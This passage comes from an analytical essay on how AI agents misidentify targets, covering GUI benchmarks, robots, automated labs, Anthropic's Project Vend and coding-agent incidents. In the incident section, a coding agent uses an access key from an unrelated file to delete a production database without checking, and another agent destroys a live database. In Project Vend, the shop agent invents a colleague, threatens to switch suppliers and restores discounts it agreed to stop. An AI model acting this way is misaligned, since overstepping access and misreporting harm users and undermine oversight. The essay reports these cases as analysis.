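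A program had detected the elements on each screen, so the researchers checked its work. Two people reviewed 100 clicks that, according to the program, had landed on a wrong element, and confirmed 92 of them as mistakes. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash reviewed another 500 and judged 94% to be real mistakes. It attributed the rest to faulty labels, unclear instructions or acceptable alternatives. Gemini might share some of the tested models' mistakes, but the human check gave a similar result.

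Different models often chose the same wrong element. Two or more models clicked the same wrong element on 55% to 79% of the targets that at least two of the ten models missed. Five or more did so on 13% to 28% of the targets that at least five missed.

Zhang and colleagues turned these shared mistakes into training data, combining 4,292 examples in which two models had clicked the same wrong element with an equal number of ordinary examples. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B to score the right element above the tempting wrong one, and its accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro rose from 54.7% to 66.0%. A further method, ReClick, enlarges three parts of the screen, produces a new click from each and compares these with the original click. It raised accuracy to 72.4%.

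The table separates the two kinds of error. The last column is whatever remains after subtracting the other two from 100%.

| Version of Qwen3-VL-8B | Correct | Wrong element | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the extra training | 54.7% | 33.8% | 11.5% |
| After training on random ordinary examples | 59.9% | 32.6% | 7.5% |
| After training on shared mistakes | 66.0% | 30.3% | 3.7% |
| The same, with ReClick | 72.4% | 25.9% | 1.8% |

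About two-thirds of the gain from training on shared mistakes came from fewer clicks on the background. Clicks on wrong elements, which the training was meant to prevent, fell by only 3.5 points. As a result, their share of all errors rose from three in four to nearly nine in ten. Accuracy can therefore rise much faster than the rate of harmful mistakes falls.

The rise from 54.7% to 66.0% is also the best case in the study. Training on random examples was enough for nearly half of that gain. In two other models, Zhang and colleagues' full method beat training on random examples by 2.4 points (30 billion parameters) and 1.1 points (8 billion parameters).

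Some clicks that benchmarks count as errors do what the instruction asked. For example, a shop may link to a product from both its picture and its title, while the benchmark accepts only one. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Click, Wrong Box*, used a program to carry out three models' clicks on a code-hosting site and an online shop. About one in five of the rejected clicks on the code-hosting site, and one in three in the shop, had the intended result. Counting these as correct raised each model's accuracy by about two percentage points.

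For ScreenSpot-v2, an easier benchmark on which leading open models score 93% to 96%, Yuan and colleagues estimate that the correction is between 0.2 and 1.8 points. That is large enough to affect comparisons between new models, where the typical reported gap is about one point, but too small to explain the errors on ScreenSpot-Pro. When the researchers reviewed rejected clicks on ScreenSpot-v2, they found that about 14% of those on web pages were correct, but only about 1% of those on desktop software, which ScreenSpot-Pro uses.

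### Moving the target or changing the wording

Most benchmarks show each screenshot once, with one instruction. A model may do well on them because it has learned where buttons usually are, and then fail when the layout changes.

Wang and colleagues tested models on 390 targets on saved web pages, changing the page and the instruction separately. The accuracy of the three 7-billion-parameter models fell by 27 to 56 points when the instruction described the target by its position ("the button above 'Email'") instead of naming it. Shrinking the page to 70% of its size lowered their accuracy by another 3 to 8 points.

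Specialised training had mixed effects on this skill. UI-TARS-1.5 followed 35.0% of the positional instructions correctly, compared with 45.0% for the general model it came from, although it was better at finding targets by name. GTA1, which had additional reinforcement learning, reached 65.8%. When Wang and colleagues trained UI-TARS-1.5 on altered pages, its results got worse on average, and 25,000 examples did more harm than 6,500, so more data doesn't guarantee fewer errors. They adjusted only a small set of added parameters, however, and more extensive training might have worked.

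Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ScreenHaystack*, tested the effect of position alone. They pasted the same icons onto screenshots at 1,600 positions, in 48,000 trials per model. All five models had "blind zones", areas where they often failed to find an icon that they could find elsewhere. The researchers then shifted real ScreenSpot-Pro screenshots to move the targets. Moving a target into a blind zone lowered accuracy by 17.6 points on average, and moving one out raised it by 8.1 points. Shifts that didn't cross the edge of a blind zone made almost no difference.

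Qwen3-VL-32B had larger blind zones than the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B, with accuracy below 80% on about 46% of the screen, compared with about 8%. The published figures imply that the larger model found only about 61% of the pasted icons, while the smaller one found about 92%. But the larger model did better on real ScreenSpot-Pro targets, both inside and outside its weakest areas. A larger model can therefore be better on realistic screens but worse at the simple task of finding an icon.

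Gaps in the training data are one likely cause of grounding errors. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B on artificial examples that left out one region of the screen, the model found 77.4% of the icons in a test covering the whole screen. After they filled the gap, it found 94.1%. A larger dataset with the same gap might not have helped. The benefit was much smaller on real data, where aiming extra examples at the blind zones raised ScreenSpot-Pro accuracy only about one point more than adding random variations did.

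*GUI-Primitives* (Jahin and Parvez, 2026) tested 19 models on seven spatial relations, including left and right, inside and outside, and nearest and farthest. The instructions came in pairs that shared a screenshot but had different targets, so a model that always clicked the most prominent element would get at least one of the two wrong. No model scored above 32%. People scored 96.9%, but their task was easier because they only had to choose between two candidate elements.

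The models mostly failed before the spatial relation mattered, with 60% to 92% of their clicks hitting neither candidate. When a click did hit one, they usually chose correctly if the relation was left or right, above or below, distance, or order in a list. They performed near chance on containment and on whether another element covered the target. Marking the two candidates on the screen raised GPT-5's accuracy from 30% to 87%.

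Scale alone didn't close the gap in this test either. The four strongest commercial models scored between 24% and 31%, and an open model with 7 billion parameters roughly matched Anthropic's much larger Claude Haiku 4.5 on the human-checked items. These results are limited evidence about current systems because the best model in the test, Claude Opus 4.7, is several releases old, and about 70% of the items used artificial screens.

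### What small error rates do over many actions

An accuracy of 95% is typical of the best open models on ScreenSpot-v2. Suppose an agent with that accuracy has to click 50 times to finish a task, its errors are independent, and any uncorrected error ruins the task. It then succeeds

0.95<sup>50</sup> ≈ 8%

of the time. Now add a check that catches nine errors in ten and lets the agent correct them. Only 0.5% of actions then go wrong, and the success rate rises to

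0.995<sup>50</sup> ≈ 78%

The table extends this calculation to weaker and stronger checks and to longer tasks.

| Errors that the check catches | Success over 50 actions | Success over 500 actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | practically none |
| Half | 28% | practically none |
| 80% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 78% | 8% |
| 99% | 98% | 78% |

An agent can complete tasks about ten times as long, with the same odds of success, if it makes errors a tenth as often or misses a tenth as many of them when checking its work. This matters for takeoff because a fully automated research cycle could involve thousands of actions.

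Frontier agents already do far better than the first row. If we assume that a typical OSWorld 2.0 task takes 100 actions, Fable 5.1's full-pass rate of 41.7% corresponds to about one fatal error every 115 actions, including planning errors. An agent that made one uncorrected error every 20 actions would complete less than 1% of tasks that long, so Fable 5.1 must either make far fewer errors or recover from most of them.

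#### Why a second model may miss the same errors

A company could have a second model choose a target for every action and stop the agent whenever the two models disagree. If both models were 95% accurate and their errors were independent, the second would be right about 95% of the time when the first was wrong, so this check would catch nearly all of the first model's errors.

Shared errors weaken this check. If the second model repeats half of the first model's mistakes, the check catches at most half of them, because the agent proceeds when the models agree. The success rate over 50 actions is then at most 28%, even though the second model is just as accurate as before.

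Zhang and colleagues found that such agreement is common, but their results don't give a rate for this calculation because they looked for any agreement among ten models, which is more likely than agreement between a particular two. In language models, the problem may grow with scale. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and found that larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

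Blind zones differ from model to model, so a second model may easily find an icon that the first overlooked. A misleading button is more likely to cause errors in both. The errors that the second model misses would then be mostly confusions between similar objects, which are also the errors most likely to trigger an unwanted action.

A more independent check is to compare the screen after each click with what the agent expected. This works well if the agent can undo the action. If the click sent a payment or permanently deleted a file, the agent learns about the mistake too late to prevent it.

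### Whether models converge on the same picture of the world

A more hopeful explanation of why models agree is that they are all learning about the same world. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues called this the platonic representation hypothesis. They proposed that models' internal representations grow more alike as the models become larger and more capable, even if one learns from images and another from text. If so, scale might reduce grounding errors by bringing every model closer to an accurate picture of the world.

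Huh and colleagues used pictures with captions. A vision model processed the pictures, a language model processed the captions, and they checked whether the two models treated the same items as close neighbours. For example, if the vision model placed a photograph of a zebra close to one of a horse, the language model should have placed their captions close together too. Better language models matched the vision models more closely. But the overlap reached only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and they left open whether that was strong or weak agreement.

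Later work has narrowed the claim that models' representations converge with scale. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Fabian Gröger and colleagues argued in 2026 that common similarity measures rise with network size even when the networks have nothing more in common. Once they corrected for this, most of the evidence for convergence in the representations' overall structure disappeared, but models still tended to agree about which items were close neighbours.

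That kind of agreement may do little to prevent grounding errors. Two checkpoints of the same model are close neighbours in almost any sensible representation, but an agent that has to delete one of them needs to know how they differ. Agreement about neighbours could even help explain why different models click the same wrong button, since they may all represent it as similar to the right one. None of these studies tested this explanation.

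Convergence also can't establish what a representation is about, because shared structure alone doesn't determine that, as Coelho Mollo and Millière argued. Models trained on overlapping data could also agree because they learned the same human descriptions, including the same mistakes.

The evidence is weaker still for unfamiliar objects, because the 2024 test used things that people had already photographed and described. It can't show whether two models would represent a new material or a new kind of training failure in the same way, or whether a representation they shared would be correct. To test this, researchers would need objects that are missing from the training data and a separate record of what those objects are.

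Li and colleagues took a small step in that direction in their experiment with the missing screen region by controlling what the model had seen. Qwen3-VL-8B still found 77.4% of the icons there, so some of its skill carried over from the rest of the screen. But only the icon's position was new, and a new kind of object would probably be harder to identify.

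## Evidence from robots, laboratories and shops

Physical objects can be harder to identify than files or buttons. A file has a path and a button has a position on the screen, but a cup can roll behind a box, and two white powders can look identical. A robot that drops a cup may still have identified the right cup and gripped it badly, so physical trials are evidence about grounding only where we can separate misidentification from clumsiness, bad judgement and delay.

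### Robots and unfamiliar objects

Many general-purpose robots run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction, such as "put the pepper in the bowl", into movements. These models often succeed at familiar tasks, but *VLA-GAUGE* (2026) warns that this doesn't show they can handle objects they have never seen. A model may also cope with new lighting or a new tabletop alone but fail when both change at once.

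*Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) compared a new model, VLAct, with a baseline on real robots, using ten runs per task. VLAct stacked cubes in 90% of runs and the baseline in 60%, a difference of only three runs. In a longer task, the researchers replaced every object with a kind absent from the training data, such as a toy chicken. The baseline often missed objects or failed to recover from a bad grasp, while VLAct kept to the sequence of steps. The baseline also tended to overlook small objects on a cluttered table. It had trouble both identifying and gripping objects, and VLAct's extra pre-training appears to have reduced both problems.

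Clumsiness seems to be a more persistent problem for robots than misunderstanding. *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) sorted the failures of four models on a small robot arm into semantic failures, such as misunderstanding the scene, and execution failures, such as a poor grip. Execution failures were common in all four models. Semantic failures varied more and were rarest in π<sub>0.5</sub>, a model from the company Physical Intelligence. The semantic category also includes reasoning errors, so it doesn't measure grounding errors exactly.

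The same tests measured how often each model recovered from a failure. π<sub>0.5</sub> recovered from 31% of its failures, Wall-X from 21%, ACT from 6% and SmolVLA from 3%. If a task has five steps, each step works first time in 90% of cases, and the robot gets one chance to recover from each failure, it finishes the task about 60% of the time with a 3% recovery rate and about 70% with a 31% rate. In the earlier calculation for screen agents, a check that caught nine errors in ten made a far bigger difference, but robots can't yet rely on anything like that check.

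Robot models improve with more training data. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) increased the training data from 3,000 to 20,000 hours of real-world robot recordings, and success on 25 tasks rose steadily, with a similar trend on three types of robot. In *RoboInter* (2026), a model got better at visual tasks, such as locating objects and predicting where to grip them, as researchers increased the share of their data they used from 10% to 100%.

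*The Curse of Precision* (2026) reviews earlier work reporting that a robot's success with new objects follows a power law in the number of variations seen in training, so each doubling brings roughly the same proportional improvement. Precision is largely a separate skill. A robot trained on thousands of plugs may recognise an unfamiliar one but still miss the socket by a millimetre.

Identification and planning could become the main limit later. *RoboInter* separates a planner, which works out intermediate information such as where to grip, from an executor, which makes the movements. When the executor received correct intermediate information, it benefited from extra data more readily than the planner did. If that pattern holds at larger scale, robots will become good at making movements before they become good at identifying objects and planning what to do with them.

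Robot researchers have learned less about model size. *Mind to Hand* (2025) kept it fixed because the task or the starting model usually determines it. The paper instead studied data, which physical constraints and labelling costs keep scarce. Nobody knows how much data is enough, either. *Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026) reports that existing generalist models use at least 1,000 to 10,000 hours, and says that understanding of the scale required is "still in its infancy". One robot working eight hours a day would need nearly seven years to record 20,000 hours, but a hundred robots would need 25 days. Developers can therefore shorten the delay by spending more, at least until the robots need tasks and objects that nobody has set up for them.

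However, more data of the same kind may not teach a robot to use the instruction. *LangForce* (2026) trained one model with images and instructions and another with images alone. On the training data, the image-only model predicted movements almost as well, with an error score of 0.13 compared with 0.08 for the other model, because the scene often reveals the task. If the robot picks up the carrot in every recording of a kitchen with a carrot on the left, a model can learn the movement without learning what "carrot" refers to. In visually different simulated scenes, the image-only model succeeded almost 0% of the time. A low training error is therefore poor evidence that a robot has connected words to objects.

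### The A-Lab and its disputed materials

People watching a robot can usually see its mistakes, such as picking up the pepper instead of the carrot. In materials science, nobody can see which crystal is in the crucible, so the laboratory has to infer it from measurements.

The A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, California, became the best-known dispute about such an inference. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (2023), Nathan Szymanski, Bernardus Rendy and colleagues reported that it had made 41 new inorganic compounds out of 58 attempted, in 17 days. They have since corrected the paper, whose title now ends in "inorganic materials". The corrected version, by Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, describes this loop:

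1. The researchers choose target compounds that calculations predict to be stable or nearly so.
2. One model, trained on published syntheses, proposes up to five recipes per target, and another proposes a temperature.
3. Robots mix the powders, heat them in a furnace, grind the product and put it in an X-ray machine.
4. Two machine-learning models work out from the X-ray pattern which compounds the product contains, and a program estimates the share of each.
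5. If the target doesn't make up more than half of the product, another program uses the results to propose a new recipe.

The X-rays provide outside correction because they pass through the actual powder, but the loop acts on step 4's interpretation of them. If step 4 wrongly reports a high yield of the target, the laboratory stops looking for a better recipe and records a success.

#### How an X-ray pattern can fit the wrong material

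The atoms in a crystal repeat regularly, so the crystal scatters X-rays strongly at certain angles and weakly at others. A plot of the strength against the angle has peaks that help identify the crystal. In Rietveld refinement, a chemist or a program starts from a proposed structure, calculates the pattern it should produce, and adjusts the details until the calculated and measured patterns agree as closely as possible.

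Two different structures can produce almost the same peaks, so a good match doesn't prove that the proposed structure is right. No single number is enough to judge it either. Toby points out in *Assuring Quality in Rietveld Refinements* that a wrong structure can score well on the usual measure of fit, and an excellent one can score badly.

The A-Lab's targets made this harder. It had no measured patterns for them, so it used patterns simulated from calculated structures. Those structures assign each atom its own place, but real crystals are often disordered. In an ordered crystal containing magnesium and nickel, for example, each metal has its own positions, while in a disordered one the two metals share positions at random. An ordered crystal may show extra peaks, but these are too faint to see if the two metals have nearly the same number of electrons, because X-rays then hardly distinguish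 them.

In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined the A-Lab's products one by one. One target contained lead, oxygen, tin and antimony, with the tin and antimony in an ordered arrangement. Tin and antimony are neighbours in the periodic table, and the diffraction pattern predicted for this target is almost identical to that of a known disordered compound. A mixture of that known compound and tin oxide explained the A-Lab's measurements well.

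In another case, the X-rays could settle the question. The target was Mg<sub>3</sub>NiO<sub>4</sub>, again with its metals in an ordered arrangement, which should have produced an extra peak at about 21.1 degrees. The measured pattern had no such peak. The size of the crystal's repeating unit also showed what the laboratory had probably made. It is 4.2140 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) in pure magnesium oxide, 4.1718 in pure nickel oxide and 4.2031 in the sample. If the size changes evenly as nickel replaces magnesium, the share of nickel is

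(4.2140 − 4.2031) / (4.2140 − 4.1718) ≈ 26%

The recipe called for 25%, so the laboratory had combined the right elements in the right proportions. But the product was a random mixture of a type chemists had studied for years.

The original paper classed 36 of the products as full successes. Leeman and colleagues found at least one of four problems in 35 of them.

| Problem | Products affected, out of 36 |
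|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fits the measured one very poorly | 18 |
| The analysis used a different structure from the one predicted | 8 |
| Nothing shows that the atoms are ordered, and a disordered version is already known | 24 |
| The analysis identified the compound correctly, but it was already known | 3 |

They concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They had to reconstruct the measurements from published plots, and they didn't claim their own fits were definitive. For most of the products, though, they only need to show that a known material explains the pattern at least as well as a new one.

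#### The reply and the correction

Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, replied to the first criticisms in December 2023 by posting more data supporting the claimed syntheses, but accepted that a person could analyse the samples better (Chemistry World, 2024). Ceder said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do, not what the best or even the average human could do outside it. Susan Latturner, a chemist at Florida State University who wasn't involved, told Chemistry World that the mistake could arise because the AI did not account for one element randomly replacing another in the same structure, so it treated every new composition as a new compound.

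In *Author Correction* (January 2026), Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues say that by "new" they meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake, which left 40 reported successes among 57 targets. After reanalysing the patterns by hand, they confirmed 36 of the 40 and declared four inconclusive. Reviewers checked the reanalysis. (The critics had examined a different set of 36.) *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) concludes that contact with the physical world doesn't remove the risk of misinterpretation.

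Both sides can be right about much of the data, because they disagree about what the target was. The corrected paper counts a synthesis as successful if it yields either the ordered compound or a partly disordered version. By that standard, the automated analysis was right in 36 of 40 cases, and the other four are uncertain. By the critics' standard, the target was the specific ordered structure that had been predicted, and about two-thirds of the claimed successes lacked evidence for it. The dispute resembles the case of the engineer and her colleague who mean different files by "the old checkpoint", though neither side calls it a grounding problem. An automated laboratory can't reliably report that it has made the intended material until someone has specified which differences matter. The ordering of the atoms might not matter for a pigment but could matter a great deal for a battery.

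The A-Lab failed to make the other 17 targets for reasons other than identification. In eleven cases, the reactions were too slow under the laboratory's conditions. The researchers obtained two more targets by regrinding some of these samples by hand and heating them to higher temperatures. Three other failures probably came from errors in the calculations that had predicted the compounds would be stable.

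The dispute also shows that correction can lag far behind experiments. Robert Palgrave, one of the critics, objected soon after the paper appeared, but the correction took more than two years. A laboratory that runs 21 experiments a day, as the A-Lab did, would complete about 16,000 in that time. If each result guides the next experiment, many of them could be based on the original mistake.

The A-Lab has since become much faster, and now works at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* Its robots still can't always deal with a jammed rack or a spilled sample. When they can't, a graduate student gets an alert at night and tries to fix the problem remotely. The laboratory is installing a furnace that will monitor reactions as they happen, which should provide more evidence about what it is making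 than an X-ray pattern taken at the end.

Software for reading the patterns is improving too. *Automation of Rietveld refinement through machine learning* (2026) used a neural network to supply the settings for a refinement, and on three sample materials the quality of fit was within 1% of that from the conventional method. This saves a lot of manual work. But the hard part of the A-Lab case was choosing among structures that fit about equally well, and improving the fit of one of them doesn't settle that choice.

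### Laboratories where the measurement gives a clear score

*Embodied Science Agents* (2026) argues that laboratory AI has become more sophisticated at reasoning at the expense of its physical grounding. Language models can now plan a whole series of experiments, but their information about the bench comes only from what instruments and people report. Results from 2026 suggest that this arrangement can work when the quantity being studied is easy to measure.

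OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks ran the most fully documented trial. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues had the language model GPT-5 look for cheaper ways to make proteins outside living cells. GPT-5 chose the amounts of cell extract, DNA, salts and other ingredients in each reaction mixture. The test protein glows green, so a mixture's brightness shows how much protein it has produced. Over six months and six rounds, the laboratory tested 29,527 mixtures. The best one made protein for $422 per gram, 40% less than the published record of $698, and produced 27% more protein per litre.

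The researchers set up the experiment so that misidentification could rarely spoil the results. A program rejected any design that the laboratory's machines couldn't carry out. Each plate held four copies of every mixture, without which GPT-5 could easily have mistaken a badly dispensed mixture for a bad recipe. Each plate also held samples with known amounts of the protein and controls that should or shouldn't glow. In the first round, the copies of some mixtures differed by more than 40%, and GPT-5 criticised this in its laboratory notes. The researchers then changed some of the stock solutions so that the machines could measure them out more accurately, which reduced the typical variation to 17%.

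Both GPT-5 and people contributed to the improvement. After the third round, people switched to a better DNA template and improved the cell extract. They also gave GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis software and the paper reporting the previous record. Costs and yields improved sharply in the next round, but the published results don't separate the effects of these changes.

Even a clear score can measure the wrong thing. The laboratory did most of its tests in plates with 384 tiny wells, but the record was for reactions in larger tubes, which get more oxygen. Among the six best mixtures, the one with the highest yield in the wells had the second-lowest yield in the tubes. The researchers therefore retested promising mixtures in tubes by hand. A loop that had optimised only the yield in the wells might have chosen a mixture that wasn't the best in the tubes.

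Biology was not the main cause of the remaining delay. In *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), OpenAI describes iteration as the bottleneck in much of life science. A reaction took about 20 hours, but a round of experiments took about a month on average. Much of the rest of that month was presumably spent running large batches, buying ingredients and fixing the process, which more machines and better planning could shorten. If only the reactions took time, six rounds would take five days.

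Google has reported a smaller case in which an experiment revealed a grounding error. In *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试*, the Chinese journalist 张 (2026) describes an AI agent that designs molecules, tests them with a liquid-handling robot and revises its designs. Software keeps a current digital copy of the workbench, including the reagent in each well and the amount left, and checks every instruction against it before the robot moves. In a test involving myoglobin, a muscle protein, the agent concluded it had found a better molecule, but control experiments showed that the molecule didn't really recognise its target. The agent then changed its design rules, and the next round went better.

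The digital copy helps the robot find the right well, but it could not have exposed this mistake. Exposing it took a control, an experiment whose result would differ if the favoured explanation were wrong. The A-Lab had no equivalent step that tested thoroughly enough whether known materials could explain each pattern. Google's system is still a research prototype, and people review its designs and supervise the robot.

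AI is also getting better at reading instruments. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and Katzenburg, November 2026) describes an agent that chose measurements, interpreted the results and ranked a set of oxidants, which are chemicals that take electrons from others. Its ranking matched one from a conventional program, and chemists confirmed its readings and the experiments it had flagged as failures. The agent worked within limits set by people and needed authorisation for any operation that changed the state of the laboratory. Adaptyv, a company that tests proteins in an automated laboratory, reports that two Claude models matched or exceeded human experts on many tasks in designing proteins that bind to a chosen target. Adaptyv measured the binding directly, so a plausible description of a protein that didn't bind would not have counted as a success.

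In these laboratories, misidentification looks manageable when people can define the result in advance and build suitable controls. The A-Lab's task was harder because a new material has no reference sample to compare it with. A takeoff that depended on discovering new materials would face this difficulty more often than one that depended on making known processes cheaper.

### An AI shopkeeper

A shop is physically simple, but running one requires keeping track of people, prices and promises. In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. They nicknamed the agent Claudius. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the shop as a refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payment. Claudius could search the web, keep notes, change prices and talk to customers on the messaging service Slack.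 It ordered stock from Andon Labs, which posed as a wholesaler, and asked the company's staff to fill the shelves. Its instructions, quoted in Willison's *Project Vend*, were to make a profit, with a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

Claudius lost money, mostly through bad judgement. It turned down $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online. After an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube and others followed, Claudius quoted prices for metal cubes without checking what they cost. The biggest fall in its net worth came from buying many cubes that it then sold at a loss. It also gave employees a 25% discount, although they were nearly all of its customers. When someone pointed this out, it agreed to stop, but it brought discounts back within days.

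Some errors did concern identification. For a while, Claudius told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist. On 31 March, it described a conversation about restocking with "Sarah" at Andon Labs, where no such person worked. When a real employee objected, it threatened to find another restocking service and said it had signed a contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address in the TV show. The next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It returned to normal after inventing a meeting in which Anthropic's security team told it the episode was an April Fool's joke. Anthropic doesn't know what caused the episode or why it ended.

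These count as grounding errors because Claudius was supposed to deal with real people and accounts. They differ from clicking the wrong button because Claudius invented Sarah rather than confusing her with somebody else. A list of real staff and a fixed payment link would have exposed or prevented most of them.

#### What newer models and better tools changed

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reported in December on a second phase, which used the newer models Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5. The table sorts the main problems by the kind of limit involved, a classification Anthropic doesn't make.

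| Problem in the first phase | Kind of limit | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| An invented payment account | Identification | A tool created payment links |
| An invented colleague | Identification | A database kept track of customers, suppliers and orders |
| Sales below cost | Judgement | The inventory always showed what Claudius had paid, and it had to research prices before quoting them |
| Too many discounts | Judgement | Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled |
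| No way to fill shelves | Dexterity | People still did it |

The business largely stopped having loss-making weeks and expanded to New York and London. It is unclear how much of this came from the better models, because the tools and instructions also changed, and employees had begun to tire of asking for discounts. According to Anthropic, one of the most effective changes was requiring Claudius to look up prices and delivery times before promising anything. Claudius then quoted higher prices and longer waits, but both were more realistic. Looking something up is an easy form of outside correction that doesn't require a smarter model.

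A second AI agent helped less. Anthropic gave Claudius a manager called Seymour Cash to impose discipline. The manager refused more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. The two agents sometimes chatted all night about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic attributes the manager's weaknesses partly to both agents using the same underlying model. This fits the finding that a model is poor at checking another model when the two share the same errors.

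Newer models still made grounding errors. While employees were voting on a name for the new manager, someone persuaded Claudius that a large group had chosen "Big Dawg". Someone then proposed "Big Mihir", after an employee called Mihir. Claudius treated the vote on a name as a vote to appoint someone and announced that Mihir himself was now the chief executive, and people had to intervene.

Most of the remaining problems came from poor judgement under pressure. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead until an employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such deals. Reporters at The Wall Street Journal also tested a machine and quickly manipulated the agent running it, according to Retail Customer Experience (2026). Anthropic suspects that training models to be helpful makes them behave like a friend who wants to be nice. If so, better identification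 would not help them much.

#### Later shops and cafés

In April 2026 Andon Labs moved on to a whole business, opening Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco run by an agent called Luna. NDTV's *Andon Market* reports that Luna received a three-year lease, a budget of $100,000 and a credit card, and has two human employees. Luna chooses the products and sets the prices. The headline of Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) suggests that its early mistakes included ordinary buying errors.

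Luna gave its own account after 13 days, in a post called *On Running a Real Business*. The post mentions suppliers who stop replying, tools that don't work and cost figures that conflict with its intended prices. Better reasoning would not remove the delay when a supplier stops replying, though Luna could order from someone else. An agent's description of its own work is weak evidence, especially after the first phase of Project Vend, but these problems are familiar to any new shop.

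The agents have no hands, so they employ people to do physical work. Fortune (2026) describes how the lead agent at a café advertised for a barista, read applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made job offers, all without needing to touch anything. A barista still makes the coffee at human speed, so physical work is now limited by the speed and cost of human labour instead of by the agents' lack of dexterity.

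It is too early to tell whether such businesses can last. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs* reports in its headline that business "boomed" in the first two weeks of an AI-run café in Stockholm. But many of the first customers may have come to see an AI run a café, and according to Luna's own post, novelty brings people in only once.

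## Evidence from AI systems that work on software and AI research

AI research mostly involves files, which a computer can easily tell apart, whereas robots and automated laboratories have to identify unlabeled objects. A software intelligence explosion would have to speed up this research. If agents identify files reliably, grounding errors may do little to slow the feedback loop that matters most for a fast takeoff.

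### What an exact name settles

Most programmers keep their code in Git, a program that records each saved version as a commit. Git calculates a commit's name from its contents and history, so changing a single character changes the name. An agent that has this name can retrieve the right version and confirm in a fraction of a second that nobody has altered it. Tests of small programs run nearly as quickly.

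In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built AI agents that looked for ways to train bad behaviour out of small language models. An AI monitor had to approve each agent's code before it ran. Each approval named the exact code it covered, so if the agent changed a line afterwards, the evaluator would not score the result. Each agent also had to describe its method before seeing any results, and couldn't later edit the description to fit them.

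But people and agents often use more convenient names, such as "main" for the current version of a program or "latest" for the newest checkpoint. These names refer to different things over time. If an agent looked up "latest" an hour ago and another agent has saved a checkpoint since, the first agent's information is out of date.

Another difficulty is that companies usually run two copies of a system, one for trying out changes, called staging, and one for customers, called production. Engineers make the copies alike so that whatever works in staging will also work in production. An agent can therefore send a sensible command to the wrong copy and see nothing unusual.

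And even when an agent has the right file, its exact name doesn't show whether the test score in it measures research ability.

### Three cases of lost data

In July 2025 Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, was trying out Gemini CLI, a Google program that lets the Gemini model run commands on a user's computer. Gupta asked it to move the contents of one folder into a new one. By Gupta's reconstruction from the log, the files disappeared in four steps:

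1. The agent ran a command to create the new folder. The command failed, but the agent carried on as though it had worked.
2. The agent told Windows to move the files into the new folder.
3. Because the folder didn't exist, Windows treated its name as a new name for the first file.
4. Each later file received the same name and overwrote the one before it.

When the agent couldn't find the files, it told Gupta, "I have failed you completely and catastrophically." It had acted on a folder that it reported creating but that didn't exist. Listing the folders after the first step would have revealed the mistake before it moved any files.

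Stale information caused a larger loss in February 2026. Alexey Grigorev, who runs free online courses for data engineers, described it in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS* (2026). Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was setting up a new website with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes servers and databases in the cloud. Terraform lists everything it manages in a state file. Grigorev had left this file on his old computer, so Terraform treated the cloud as empty and began duplicating what was already there.

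Grigorev asked the agent to remove the duplicates and meanwhile supplied the old state file. The agent replaced the new state file with the old one, which listed the live course platform and its database, and then had Terraform destroy everything in it. Terraform can print a list of what it is about to destroy, and someone who read that list would have seen the database. Amazon's support staff restored the data about a day later.

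PocketOS makes software for car-rental companies. In April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, reported that a coding agent had deleted the company's production database in nine seconds. The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, was working in staging when it had a problem with its credentials. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume, using an access key it had found in an unrelated file. The volume held the production data and recent backups. In the explanation that Crane published, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it hadn't checked.

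An agent's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence, but this one fits the events. The agent's command deleted exactly the volume whose unique identifier it contained. The identifier didn't show which environment the volume served, but the agent could have looked that up. The agent's plan was also bad, since nobody had asked it to delete anything. The hosting company later recovered the data.

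In all three cases, one extra command would have retrieved the correct information from the computer system, which makes the errors look like a temporary limit. Developers don't need a more capable model to withhold the keys to production from an agent, keep backups where it can't reach them, or require it to list what it is about to delete.

#### How common such errors are

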